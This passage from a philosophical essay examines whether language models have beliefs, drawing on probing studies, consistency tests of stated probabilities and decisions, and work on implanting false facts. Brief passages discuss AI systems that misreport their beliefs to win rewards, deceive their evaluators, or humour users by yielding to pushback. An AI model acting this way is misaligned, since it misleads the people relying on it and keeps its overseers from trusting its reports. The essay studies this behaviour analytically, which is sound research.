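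Herrmann and Levinstein object that the argument infers how a system works from what its training rewards, much like the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner warn against. Evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants, whether or not it made their beliefs accurate. Humans still track the truth about some things because doing so helped them survive. Similarly, a model might track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a physics textbook, whose words a model could predict better if it had some internal grasp of the physics.

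The phrase "all it does" could mean that the model's only output is a prediction, which is true but doesn't explain how the model arrives at it. It could also mean that the network only matches sequences of words. If true, that might rule out beliefs, but we would have to look inside the network to find out.

This is not true of every sequence predictor. Researchers could tell from the activations of the Othello network mentioned earlier whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When they altered this record of the board, the network's predicted moves changed to match. Other researchers later suggested that the network predicts moves using thousands of narrow rules, but those rules would still start from the recorded position of the pieces.

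The comparison with evolution is limited because an animal that is wrong about predators may get eaten, whereas training penalises a base model for failing to reproduce people's written mistakes. We therefore have less reason to expect the model to track the truth where people are often wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein claim only that the possibility deserves investigation.

### Is truth the right standard?

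Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, give a stronger version of the argument. They assume for the sake of argument that a language model represents the world, but deny that this is enough for belief. A state is a belief only if truth is the standard it has to meet. If I believe that I am the head chef of a French restaurant when I am not, my belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining the same thing.

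On one view, beliefs are judged by whether they are true, but the states of a base model are judged by how much they help to predict the training text. A model might predict best by representing the world as simpler than it is. That representation would be false but would still do what it was supposed to do, so it wouldn't be a belief.

The purpose of a whole system may not settle the purpose of each part. Natural selection favoured hearts because they helped animals reproduce, but the heart's function is to pump blood. Similarly, a state in a network could have the function of tracking whether something is true, even though it acquired that function because it improved predictions. Hofweber and colleagues can reply that training would favour a false state if it improved predictions more. But evolution can also favour false beliefs in animals. A rabbit that takes every rustle for a fox may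 live longer than a more accurate rabbit, but it is still mistaken when there is no fox. If the rabbit's beliefs are subject to a standard of truth despite what evolution rewarded, we need a further reason to say that a model's states couldn't be.

Hofweber and colleagues don't extend their conclusion to all language models. They think that when human raters reward truthful answers in post-training, a model's states can acquire truth as a new standard and so become beliefs. But raters can only reward what they think is true. If training on what people wrote ties a model's states to the text rather than to the world, training on what raters approve of might tie them to the raters' opinions.

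### Reading truth from activations

Herrmann and Levinstein propose to decide the matter by looking for an internal state that does the work of a belief. They set four standards for it, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the state is mostly right about matters on which we would expect the model to be right.
- **Coherence:** it is roughly consistent, applies to combinations of sentences, and stays the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't.
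- **Uniformity:** it takes the same form across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model tends to rely on it, in the way suited to a belief, when working out what to output.

The usual tool for this search is a probe, a small separate program that receives the model's activations but never sees the sentence. Researchers run many sentences through the model, label each one true or false, and train the probe to recover the labels. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

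score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

A linear probe classifies a sentence as true if a weighted sum of the model's activations is above zero. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a "truth direction" if sentences whose activations lie further along it tend to be true.

An accurate probe may be detecting something other than truth. Researchers can test it only on settled questions, where the true statements are mostly also easy to verify online and accepted by scientists. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell built probes that scored well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences containing "not", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

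*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) examines this failure layer by layer. The study trained a probe at each layer on simple affirmative facts, then tested it on other tasks at the same layer. Its measure of success was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. From layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative sentences. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on the negated versions was about 0, which means they almost always scored false sentences above true ones. Probes trained in the middle layers worked well on both.

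A score near 0 is more informative than a score near 0.5, because a probe has to detect something to be wrong so reliably. It may detect whether the words belong together. "Paris" goes with "France" with or without a "not" between them, so such a probe would label "Paris is not the capital of France" true and "Paris is not the capital of Spain" false.

Another explanation comes from Bürger and colleagues, who concluded that models have two relevant directions. One separates true sentences from false ones in general, and the other reverses when the sentence is negated. We can sketch their combined effect as

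score = t × (g + s × p)

where t is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, p is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one, and g and s are the strengths with which the probe picks up the general and the reversing direction. If g is 0.2 and s is 1, a true affirmative sentence scores 1.2, but a true negated one scores −0.8 and the probe calls it false. If g is 1 and s is 0.2, the negated sentence scores 0.8 and the probe gets it right. A shift of this kind between early and middle layers would produce the pattern that the 2026 experiment found.

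How well a probe works on negated sentences may also depend on the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tests this on base and post-trained versions of three Llama models, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. For each of six topics, the researchers trained probes on affirmative sentences and tested them on the negated ones. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a lenient standard, since a probe could meet it by ranking a true sentence above a false one 55 times in 100.

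Coherence requires more than handling "not" correctly. If the model's state encodes degrees of belief, the degrees for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" should add up to 1, and a conjunction should never get a higher degree than either of its parts. But coherence can't identify belief by itself. The sentences that are true in a well-made novel are consistent with one another, and the sentences that most people in the West believe are more or less consistent too, so a probe that found either set would pass a coherence test.

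Uniformity is the standard with the weakest connection to belief. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that affirmative and negative sentences about cities could have different truth directions, which Herrmann and Levinstein take as weak evidence against uniformity. But they introduced this standard largely because a scattered representation would be hard for us to find and read. If a model recorded truths about cities in one way and truths about numbers in another, they say, it would still have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of truth. A person's brain might also record truths about different subjects in different ways.

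### Using a belief when the only output is text

A probe might be able to tell whether a statement is true from activations that play no part in the model's predictions, just as a doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her hand even though the hand doesn't use that information. To test whether those activations affect the predictions, researchers have to change them and see what happens to the output.

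Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true or false, changed the activations that seemed to encode "true" into those for "false", or the reverse, and measured the change in the probabilities of the words "True" and "False". But this task is close to the one used to train a probe, so the experiment shows only a narrow use of those activations. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a broader test, in which a prompt asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If researchers altered the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and the model then recommended the newspaper, this would be evidence that it relied on that state to choose.

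Even here, we can't define use as producing true sentences, because, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, true beliefs help a liar as much as an honest person. A base model has to continue the words of both. Suppose one story has an honest guide and another has a guide who always lies, and a tourist asks each of them whether Paris is in France. If the model relies on a single state for the fact, reversing that state should change the honest guide's answer from yes to no and the liar's from no to yes. If only the honest guide's answer changed, the state might be one that makes the model write "yes", rather than a belief about Paris.

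A follower of Stalnaker will object that this still isn't the relevant kind of use, because the state only helps determine a list of probabilities, and a bare model has no desires for those probabilities to serve. Herrmann and Levinstein require that beliefs guide action, "whatever those actions are", and count the model's output as enough. That standard alone would be too generous, since a forecasting program also uses its reading of air pressure to calculate the chance of rain. But such a reading has no negations or conjunctions and represents nothing about Paris. Separating beliefs from ordinary readings therefore depends heavily on the other three standards.

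### Believing or only accepting

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that internal evidence can't settle what a model believes. They use the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing a claim and accepting it. For example, a barrister may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent. She draws conclusions from this claim, keeps her other statements consistent with it and bases her strategy on it, but she doesn't believe it and wouldn't act on it outside the trial. An acceptance can guide output, cohere with other states and occur across many subjects, so a state could meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standards without being a belief.

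With people, we distinguish belief from acceptance by changing the situation. Beliefs respond to evidence and otherwise stay much the same across contexts, while acceptances depend on the practical stakes. Friedman and Duede think current probes are too coarse to detect this difference. They think researchers should start by observing what models do in many kinds of conversation, varying the prompts, the available tools and the earlier exchanges.

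They compare this with the study of weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings by producing electric fields. Researchers first studied the fish's responses by applying signals to the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that such signals come from other fish, while prey produce narrower ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism in the brain that they would otherwise have missed.

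The barrister example shows that we need evidence from more than one context, but not all of it has to be behavioural. Researchers could change the stakes in a prompt and then read the activations again. Friedman and Duede have a stronger argument if they mean that researchers need behaviour to interpret those readings. We could hardly recognise an activation as a sign of acceptance without having seen how a model that accepts something behaves differently from one that believes it.

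This argument supports a modified form of the evidential claim, because the behaviour it concerns consists largely of moves in a conversation. A base model can produce those moves when a program samples text from it, whether or not the model pursues any goal, so the argument does not support the constitutive claim.

### Whose belief is it?

Changing the context raises a difficulty with a base model, because a new prompt can also change whose writing the model is continuing. The model may give a high probability to words that put the Earth at the centre of the universe after a letter from a medieval astronomer, but not after a modern textbook. Jacob Andreas argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that language models can infer and represent the beliefs and goals of whoever produced a text, and use them to predict what comes next.

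Representing an author's belief is different from sharing it. A novelist can track what a jealous husband suspects without suspecting his wife herself. The novelist also has beliefs of her own, and we can't assume that a base model does. To have a belief about the Earth, a model would need a state that stayed the same when the author changed, in addition to the states that recorded what each author thought. Researchers could look for one by attributing the same false statement to the astronomer and the textbook. A probe that found the model's own belief should classify the statement as false both times, whereas a probe that found the author's belief should classify it differently depending on the author.

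If researchers found only the second kind of state, the model might still have beliefs about authors, even if it had none about planets. Similarly, a historian who knows that the astronomer put the Earth at the centre has a true belief about the astronomer. Hofweber and colleagues would deny that the model has even these beliefs, because they apply their argument to a model's representations of the people who produced the text as well as to its representations of the world.

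### Libraries and Marion Starlight

If a base model has no beliefs, we need another explanation of how it can produce so much sensible text. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people know without knowing anything themselves. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) defends a version of this view and then presents a problem for it.

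One objection to comparing language models to libraries is that libraries contain only what people have put in them, while language models produce new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald respond with two examples. If a page of a biography blows into a photocopier, the word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, because the copy comes from a page that somebody wrote. In the second example, a program takes the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replaces the name with another from its files. It might print "Plato was born in 1564", which is false and possibly new. The sentence still means something, because its words get their meaning from the texts they came from and the program preserves the grammar.

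A program that picked words at random might print the sentence about Shakespeare by luck, but Lederman and Mahowald think the sentence would mean no more than the same marks made by wind in sand. A language model's output can have meaning because it depends on whether people could understand the training text. If developers had trained the model on gibberish, it would produce gibberish. The library view can therefore explain how new sentences made from old words have meaning.

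Names that a model invents are harder to explain than names it learned from its training text. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and relate some facts. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution, grew paranoid and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference from the training text if nobody had called him that. The problem is harder still if a model draws a picture out of typed characters and names its parts, because those parts didn't exist before.

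Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the name gets its reference from the intentions of the people who rated the model's answers, its designers, the user or the reader. They reply that a model whose answers were never rated might also produce a name that refers, that the designers might have built the model only to measure the probability of sentences, and that the prompt might have come from a random process. Appealing to readers would count too many things as words. If a frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" before wet weather, English speakers could learn from it that rain was coming, but the croak would still not be an English word.

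If the model has intentions, a simple explanation of why "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre is that the model intended it to. Lederman and Mahowald count this as some evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Hattangadi and Schoubye also connect meaning with intention, but they argue that the model's words have no meaning because it has no intentions. Which argument is better depends on whether we are more confident that the name refers to someone or that the model has no intentions.

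A defender of the library view could also say that the description determines whom the name refers to. "Committee of Public Safety" already has a meaning, and the description as a whole may pick out one man. But much of it also fits Saint-Just, another member of the committee, who died on the same day. If the name refers to Robespierre rather than Saint-Just, something more than the words on the page must determine this. It could be a state inside the model, which might represent Robespierre without being an intention.

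The example is also weaker evidence about base models, since GPT-4 had been post-trained. Lederman and Mahowald conjecture that models without training on human ratings could do the task well enough, but they don't report testing this.

### What each theory allows

Under Stalnaker's definition, a bare model can have beliefs only if it also has desires. Pretraining improves the model's predictions without giving it a desire for accuracy, in the sense of a disposition to bring accurate predictions about. The text is already fixed, so the algorithm never rewards the model for making it easier to predict. Under Schwitzgebel's version of dispositionalism, the model would be at most a borderline case of a believer, unless it also had conscious experiences.

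Interpretationism gives more support for attributing beliefs to a model once a program draws text from it. If a model is told that Lu is a professor of French history, it may go on to write that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. We could in principle explain this text from the model's billions of weights, but nobody could use that explanation to predict the next sentence. Lederman and Mahowald argue that supposing the model *believes* Lu is a professor gives us mostly accurate predictions with very little effort, and for an interpretationist, having a belief amounts to being predictable in this way. In a base model, however, the supposed belief may last only as long as the text about Lu, and it may be better attributed to the author or character than to the network. An interpreter has much less to explain when nobody draws text from the model.

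Representationalists disagree about what role a state must play to count as a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein note that even on theories like Fodor's, beliefs generally can't be separated from desires, which would again exclude a model that only predicts text. On a less demanding theory, the state only has to shape the model's predictions, and the question becomes whether any state meets the four standards. Goldstein and Levinstein call the evidence so far inconclusive.

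Suppose researchers found a state in a base model that stayed the same whether a text's author was honest or lying, and however the text was worded. Suppose also that altering this state changed the model's output appropriately. On the less demanding theory, the model would have a belief, even though it had never pursued anything. A follower of Stalnaker could accept these findings and still deny that the model had a belief.

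## Do chat assistants act on stable beliefs?

Unlike a base model, which continues the writing of many different authors, a chat assistant answers as a single character, so we can test whether its answers are consistent. Suppose an assistant puts a patient's chance of kidney disease at 70 per cent. If it believes this, it should also recommend a test and accept a bet on the disease at even odds. A system that only produced a plausible reply to each prompt might do neither.

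### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran this kind of test on nine language models, with 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical cases, the model reads the profile of someone in a US national health survey, including age, weight and medical history, and has to judge whether that person has chronic kidney disease. Other cases use transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves. The model sees what one innocent player could see and has to judge whether a particular other player is a werewolf. In the social science cases, the model reads a description of a survey experiment and has to judge whether one condition produced a higher average result than the other.

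For every case, Smolin and Wilder asked for 16 answers. Three were judgements of likelihood, given as a number between 0 and 1, a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five ranges of probability. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient for kidney disease. The other 12 formed four triplets, each describing the same choice in three ways.

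In one triplet, a bet pays 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not. If p is the probability of disease, the average gain from accepting is

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

which is positive when p is above 1/3. Another prompt replaces the bet with a decision about screening, in which missing a case of the disease costs twice as much as a false alarm. Not screening then costs 2p on average and screening costs 1 − p, so screening is cheaper when p is above 1/3. The last prompt tells the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3 per cent. A model that puts the probability at 0.4 should say yes to all three prompts, and a model that puts it at 0.2 should say no to all three. The other triplets raise the ratio from 2 to 4, 9 and 19, which lowers the threshold to 20, 10 and 5 per cent.

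Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single hidden number, z, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. They interpret z as the model's degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that the patient has the disease (or that the player is a werewolf, and so on). The chance P that the model says yes to a given decision depends on z as follows:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + β × ln(z / (1 − z))

Here α reflects how readily the model answers yes on that decision, and β reflects how sharply its answer depends on z. Each decision has the same α and β for every case, and each case has the same z for every decision. If α is 1.39 and β is 2, for example, the model answers yes half the time when z is 1/3, 80 per cent of the time when z is 0.5, and 20 per cent of the time when z is 0.2. If α is 6.93 and β is 10, it still answers yes half the time when z is 1/3, but almost always when z is 0.5 and almost never when z is 0.2.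 This is close to how someone strictly following the 33.3 per cent rule would behave.

Smolin and Wilder keep the formula simple because, with a complicated enough decoding rule, a single number could encode any pattern of answers, and a good fit would then prove little. They also require β to be positive, so that a higher degree of belief never makes a yes less likely.

They estimated α and β from some of the cases and made predictions about others. For each new case, they inferred z from the three judgements of likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, inferring z from the decisions to predict the judgements.

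For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and accounted for about 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. The nine models were Gemma 3 in three sizes (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, and two versions of GPT-5.6 called Luna and Terra.

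In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two of the three ways of describing a choice and predicted answers to the third. They did the same with the three domains. The predictions stayed accurate for the strongest models but became considerably worse for the weaker ones. Allowing two hidden numbers per case, or more flexible curves, didn't improve the results.

Weaker models also showed framing effects, answering equivalent questions differently because of the wording. They often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the same choice in another form. A person who dislikes gambling might do the same, and Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether this is irrational. They suggest that weaker models may still have degrees of belief, because their answers rise and fall with z, but may not hold them as probabilities to which they can apply a rule. Framing effects largely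 disappeared in the strongest models. For the best of these, a single stated probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers.

### What the design leaves out

All the choices in this study are one-off and hypothetical. Nobody screens a patient or awards points because of the model's answer, and in the Werewolf prompts the model is asked to imagine voting on the last day of the game. It therefore never has to deal with the results of a bad choice. Most of the decision prompts also state what is at stake, so the model doesn't need a goal of its own. The study can show that a model has something that works like a belief when someone else supplies the desire.

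Each prompt in the study contains the whole case, so the model doesn't have to remember what it concluded earlier. Consistent answers show that it draws similar conclusions from the same information each time. This is one kind of stability, but it is different from keeping a belief over time.

A spreadsheet could pass the medical part of the test. It could calculate each patient's risk from a formula, report the result as a probability, and compare it with a threshold to make a decision. Few people would say that it believed anything about the patient. But the same spreadsheet couldn't work out which Werewolf player was lying. The strongest models come closer to meeting Bennett's unity condition, because they respond appropriately to medical histories, accusations and descriptions of experiments, which have little in common except that each is evidence about something unknown. This makes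 it less likely that one simple mechanism accounts for their answers, although the study doesn't examine how the models produce them.

### When choices contradict stated confidence

Earlier experiments found much less agreement between what models state and what they choose. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small). They measured each model's confidence in answers to forecasting questions from the website Metaculus, then gave it the market's probability and asked it to bet in line with its beliefs. A model with 0.7 confidence in an event should bet that the event will happen if the market's probability is 0.5. No model bet on the side its confidence favoured more than 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models often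 bet on the other side more than half the time.

Every model except Gemma always chose the right side when Pal and colleagues offered mistaken odds on a fair coin, so most of the models could bet correctly. The market's probability was new evidence that might reasonably have changed a model's estimate, but this doesn't explain why the models bet on the wrong side. If a model moved from 0.7 to 0.6, partway towards a lower market probability, it should still bet that the event will happen.

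The bets themselves were fairly consistent. Each model bet under two instructions about how to value money, and the directions of its bets under one had a correlation of about 90 per cent with those under the other. So something steady seems to have guided the bets, though it could have been a habit such as backing the favourite. Pal and colleagues accept that their measures may have missed the confidence the models relied on. One measure, for example, used the probabilities of one-letter answers, which did not let the model reason first. They also think it plausible that the models had no fixed confidence.

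Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), again including Wilder, looked for a milder kind of disagreement in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks, involving heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. Each model stated the probability of a condition and, in a separate conversation, either diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

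We couldn't work out Ana's belief about rain from her umbrella without knowing what she wanted. Yamin and colleagues partly avoid this problem by asking whether *any* set of preferences could make a model's choices fit its stated probabilities. They show that such preferences can exist only if two conditions hold. As the model's stated probability that a patient is ill rises, its choices should shift towards those that make more sense if the patient is ill. And once we know the stated probability, also knowing the model's choice shouldn't help us predict whether the patient is ill.

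To see why the second condition matters, suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease but diagnoses only 40 of them with it. If the stated probability reflects everything the model has picked up about their health, those 40 should be ill no more often than the other 60. If they are ill more often, the model's diagnoses reflect information missing from the stated probability.

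All 16 combinations of model and task failed this second condition, though often by a small margin. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 5 or 6 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and both versions of GPT-5, and by 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. The models did better on the first condition. Their choices clearly shifted in the right direction in nine combinations, and only Llama on the fever task clearly violated the condition.

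These failures count against treating a stated probability as the model's belief, but they don't show that the model has no belief. An experienced doctor may give two patients the same odds and still send only one for a scan, because of a worry she hasn't factored into the odds. Similarly, a model's decisions could draw on information that its statements leave out. Yamin and colleagues also caution that a model that passed both tests would behave like some nearly rational agent that held the stated belief, but could still be deliberately misreporting.

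*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models can often state their uncertainty accurately but fail to act on it, even when the prompt describes severe penalties for mistakes. The paper attributes this to the models lacking the agency or strategy to act on the risk. But the models may also have no desire to avoid imaginary penalties. Someone who knows she is probably wrong but doesn't care about losing points has no reason to hold back her answer. This is Bennett's triangle again, since we can't tell from the answer alone whether the model lacks the belief that it is probably wrong or the desire to avoid the penalty.

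Smolin and Wilder's study provides more favourable evidence partly because it includes newer models. The models were also prompted to reason before each answer and given the same information every time. However, Pal and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models, so greater capability does not guarantee consistency. They also found that calibration, meaning how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right, did little to predict whether the model would act on that confidence.

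### Probabilities that don't add up

A model can act on its stated probabilities even if those probabilities don't fit together. Suppose an assistant gives a patient a 20 per cent chance of having a disease. It also estimates that a certain symptom occurs in 60 per cent of people with the disease and 15 per cent of people without it. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of disease once the symptom appears should be

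(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.12 / 0.24 = 0.5

If the assistant gives 0.7 instead, its answer conflicts with its own estimates, whether or not 0.7 is accurate.

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured how far language models depart from this rule when they take in evidence. Some methods of having a model update its probabilities gave nearly Bayesian results, while with others the model seemed to use a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often performed better than exact Bayesian calculation, and Chen and colleagues infer that the models' initial probabilities described the world poorly. In the example above, 0.7 might be closer to the truth than 0.5 because the assistant's estimates about the symptom were wrong. Its practical judgement would then be better than the beliefs it gave to support that judgement.

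*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that stronger models mostly give coherent probabilities within one dialogue, but that probabilities from separate conversations often break basic rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of all the alternatives should add up to 1. Coherence is easier within a dialogue because the model can read its earlier answers and fit the next one to them, which it can do without having a stable belief. Answers from separate conversations are therefore better evidence of whether an assistant has a belief that lasts beyond a single conversation.

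Even within a single exchange, consistency can decline. *From Drift to Coherence* reports that when a model answers the same question repeatedly, its probabilities drift at first, although it has received no new evidence. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models' updates about hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy, become less consistent with Bayes' theorem as the interaction goes on. In *BayesBench*, Jiang and Efroni (2026) tested seven models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were better at inferring an unknown quantity from accumulating evidence. But this improvement didn't reliably make them better at predicting what would happen next.

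None of this rules out belief, since people have beliefs without being good at probability. Many people will say that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank clerk than a bank clerk, though every feminist bank clerk is a bank clerk. McCarthy required only that a machine's beliefs be fairly consistent. Yamin and colleagues also found that models whose probabilities fit their decisions well didn't necessarily give probabilities that fit well with one another. The fit with decisions is more relevant to whether an assistant acts on its beliefs, while the fit among probabilities is more relevant to whether those beliefs are exact probabilities.

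Coherent updating may not come from training as an assistant. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* reports that among models that had only been pretrained, the larger and more capable ones were more consistent with the theorem. If coherent updating were enough for belief, some of these models would be candidates for having beliefs too.

### Implanted facts and pressure from users

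Beliefs usually affect how we think about many other things. Someone who comes to believe a bridge has closed will allow more time for her journey, expect traffic on the next bridge and doubt a friend who claims to have just driven across. Researchers can look for similar effects by training a model on a false claim and seeing how much it changes the model's responses to related questions.

In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum and colleagues implanted claims in a model and tested whether it used them in problems several steps removed from them, whether it kept to them under challenge, and whether probes found them represented in the same way as its ordinary knowledge. Putting a claim in a prompt or editing the network directly had only shallow effects. Training the model on many machine-written documents that treated the claim as true often worked much better. But claims that contradicted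 basic knowledge about the world tended to be brittle, and the model represented them differently from what it already knew.

We should expect roughly these failures if beliefs depend on one another, as Davidson thought. You could persuade someone that a particular bridge has closed, but it would be hard to persuade her that bridges have never existed, because too much of what she knows would have to change. The successes are also some evidence of belief rather than acceptance, because an implanted fact, unlike the barrister's assumption about her client, affects the model's answers in many settings.

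Pal and colleagues tested whether their seven models would keep an answer when a user challenged it. They asked questions about science, general facts, mathematics and computer code, then replied with a statement such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect". An assistant that acts on its confidence should keep its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones, and the models generally did so to a moderate degree. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were clearly the most consistent, while the Gemini models did no better than the small open ones. The open models became somewhat more consistent when prompted to stick to their confident beliefs and be flexible about the rest.

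An assistant that gives in to a user's objection may or may not have changed its mind. The objection is evidence, and someone who isn't sure of an answer should take it seriously. But people also sometimes agree just to end an argument. To tell the difference, researchers could follow the challenge with related questions and decisions, as in Smolin and Wilder's design. If the assistant has accepted that a bridge is closed, it should also plan a route that avoids it. If it has only gone along with the user, it might agree that the bridge is closed and still send her across it.

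*BASIL* (2025), a study of models' tendency to agree with their users, avoids the issue by using "belief" only for the probabilities a model states when prompted, without assuming that they correspond to anything inside the model. This is a reasonable way to measure how much a user influences an assistant's answers. But the definition counts any change in the stated probability as a change of belief, even when the assistant is only humouring the user.

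### When talking is all a system does

If a man tells us that the ice on a pond will hold his weight but then walks around the pond, we conclude that he doesn't believe what he said, because his actions are better evidence than his words. We can't check a simple chat assistant's claims this way. If we ask which route it would take, it replies with more text, and we have to decide whether to treat that text as an action or as another claim.

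*Confident at the moment of action* (2026) makes a similar point about question-and-answer tests. In these tests, the answer that researchers score is also the model's statement of what it believes, so they have nothing separate to compare the statement with. The paper instead examines games with hidden information, where a model states a belief and makes a move, and finds that the two can disagree.

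The decisions in Smolin and Wilder's study fall somewhere between statements and actions. Choosing to accept a bet is different from stating a probability, and the two could have conflicted. But several of the medical prompts ask whether the model would *recommend* screening or accepting the bet. The replies are therefore a kind of advice, and a skilled adviser can give perfectly consistent advice without believing the assumptions behind it. Moves in a game also reveal less about belief than walking round a pond does if the model has no interest in winning.

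The way assistants are trained makes their statements harder to interpret. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, imagine an AI system that answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers also want to know whether the sun was shining, but they can't observe this, so they can reward only answers that look right given what they know. A system that honestly reports its own estimate may get the same rewards as one that predicts which answer the developers would accept. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct.

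Their proof assumes that the system has beliefs, so it isn't evidence that chat assistants have any. But it does affect how we interpret consistent answers, because both systems could give coherent answers about sunshine, but only one would be reporting what it believes. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, raises a related doubt about stated confidence, which may reflect how committed a model is to an answer more than how likely the answer is to be right.

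Changing the circumstances can help show whether behaviour reflects a belief or a learned response. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned only that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests a learned response. Researchers can similarly vary what the user appears to know and see whether an assistant's statements change as we would expect if it held a particular belief. But a new prompt may change what the assistant believes as well as what it is willing to say, so this method doesn't always give a clear answer.

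In another experiment, Pal and colleagues asked models trivia questions and told them they could use a reliable search tool if they were unsure. A model that doubts its answer should search more often. Most models did, but the connection was only moderate, and it was close to zero for some combinations of model and measure. Searching when in doubt is a small step towards goal-directed activity, because the model is acting to find the answer. It is therefore better evidence of doubt than the words "I'm not sure", which an assistant might have learned to add to sound polite.

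### What successful prediction shows

Interpretationists have the strongest reason to conclude that the best assistants have beliefs, because Smolin and Wilder could predict their answers well by attributing a degree of belief to them in each case. An interpretationist would also have to attribute desires to them, but could begin with a desire to do what the prompt asks. Weaker models would be partial or doubtful cases. How accurate the predictions must be is a matter of judgement, and one-off choices are easier to predict than a long course of action.

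For a dispositionalist, answering and choosing consistently are part of what it is to have a belief. How large a part depends on how much verbal dispositions count relative to others, such as dispositions to be surprised or to act without a prompt. A follower of Stalnaker would ask whether the assistant has any desires for its beliefs to serve. A disposition to carry out whatever task it receives may be enough, but hypothetical choices don't show how firmly it would pursue the task when something got in the way.

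Representationalists will point out that z is a number researchers calculate from a model's answers. A good fit doesn't show that the network contains a single state corresponding to z, because the model might estimate the risk afresh for each prompt. To look for such a state, researchers could search for activations that vary with z from case to case, alter them, and see whether the stated probabilities, bets and recommendations change together. If these all changed together, the model would have an internal state that plays much of the role representationalists assign to belief.

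These experiments don't refute the constitutive claim, because its defenders can say that the models only chose what would best serve goals the researchers had described. The evidential claim does need qualifying, because for the best models in Smolin and Wilder's study, a single stated probability was almost as informative as all the other answers together. Observers may therefore not need to watch such a model act every time they want to know what it believes, though researchers learned this only by comparing the stated probabilities with choices.

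## Do AI systems that carry out tasks want or value anything?

Smolin and Wilder told the model in most of their prompts how bad it would be to miss a case of kidney disease, so the model didn't need to care about the patient. To find out what a system itself wants, we could leave out the stakes and ask which of two outcomes it prefers. A traveller who always picks the window seat presumably wants to sit by the window.

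### Fitting utilities to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models this kind of question. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer as a state of the world. The model could answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each question with the outcomes in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each one.

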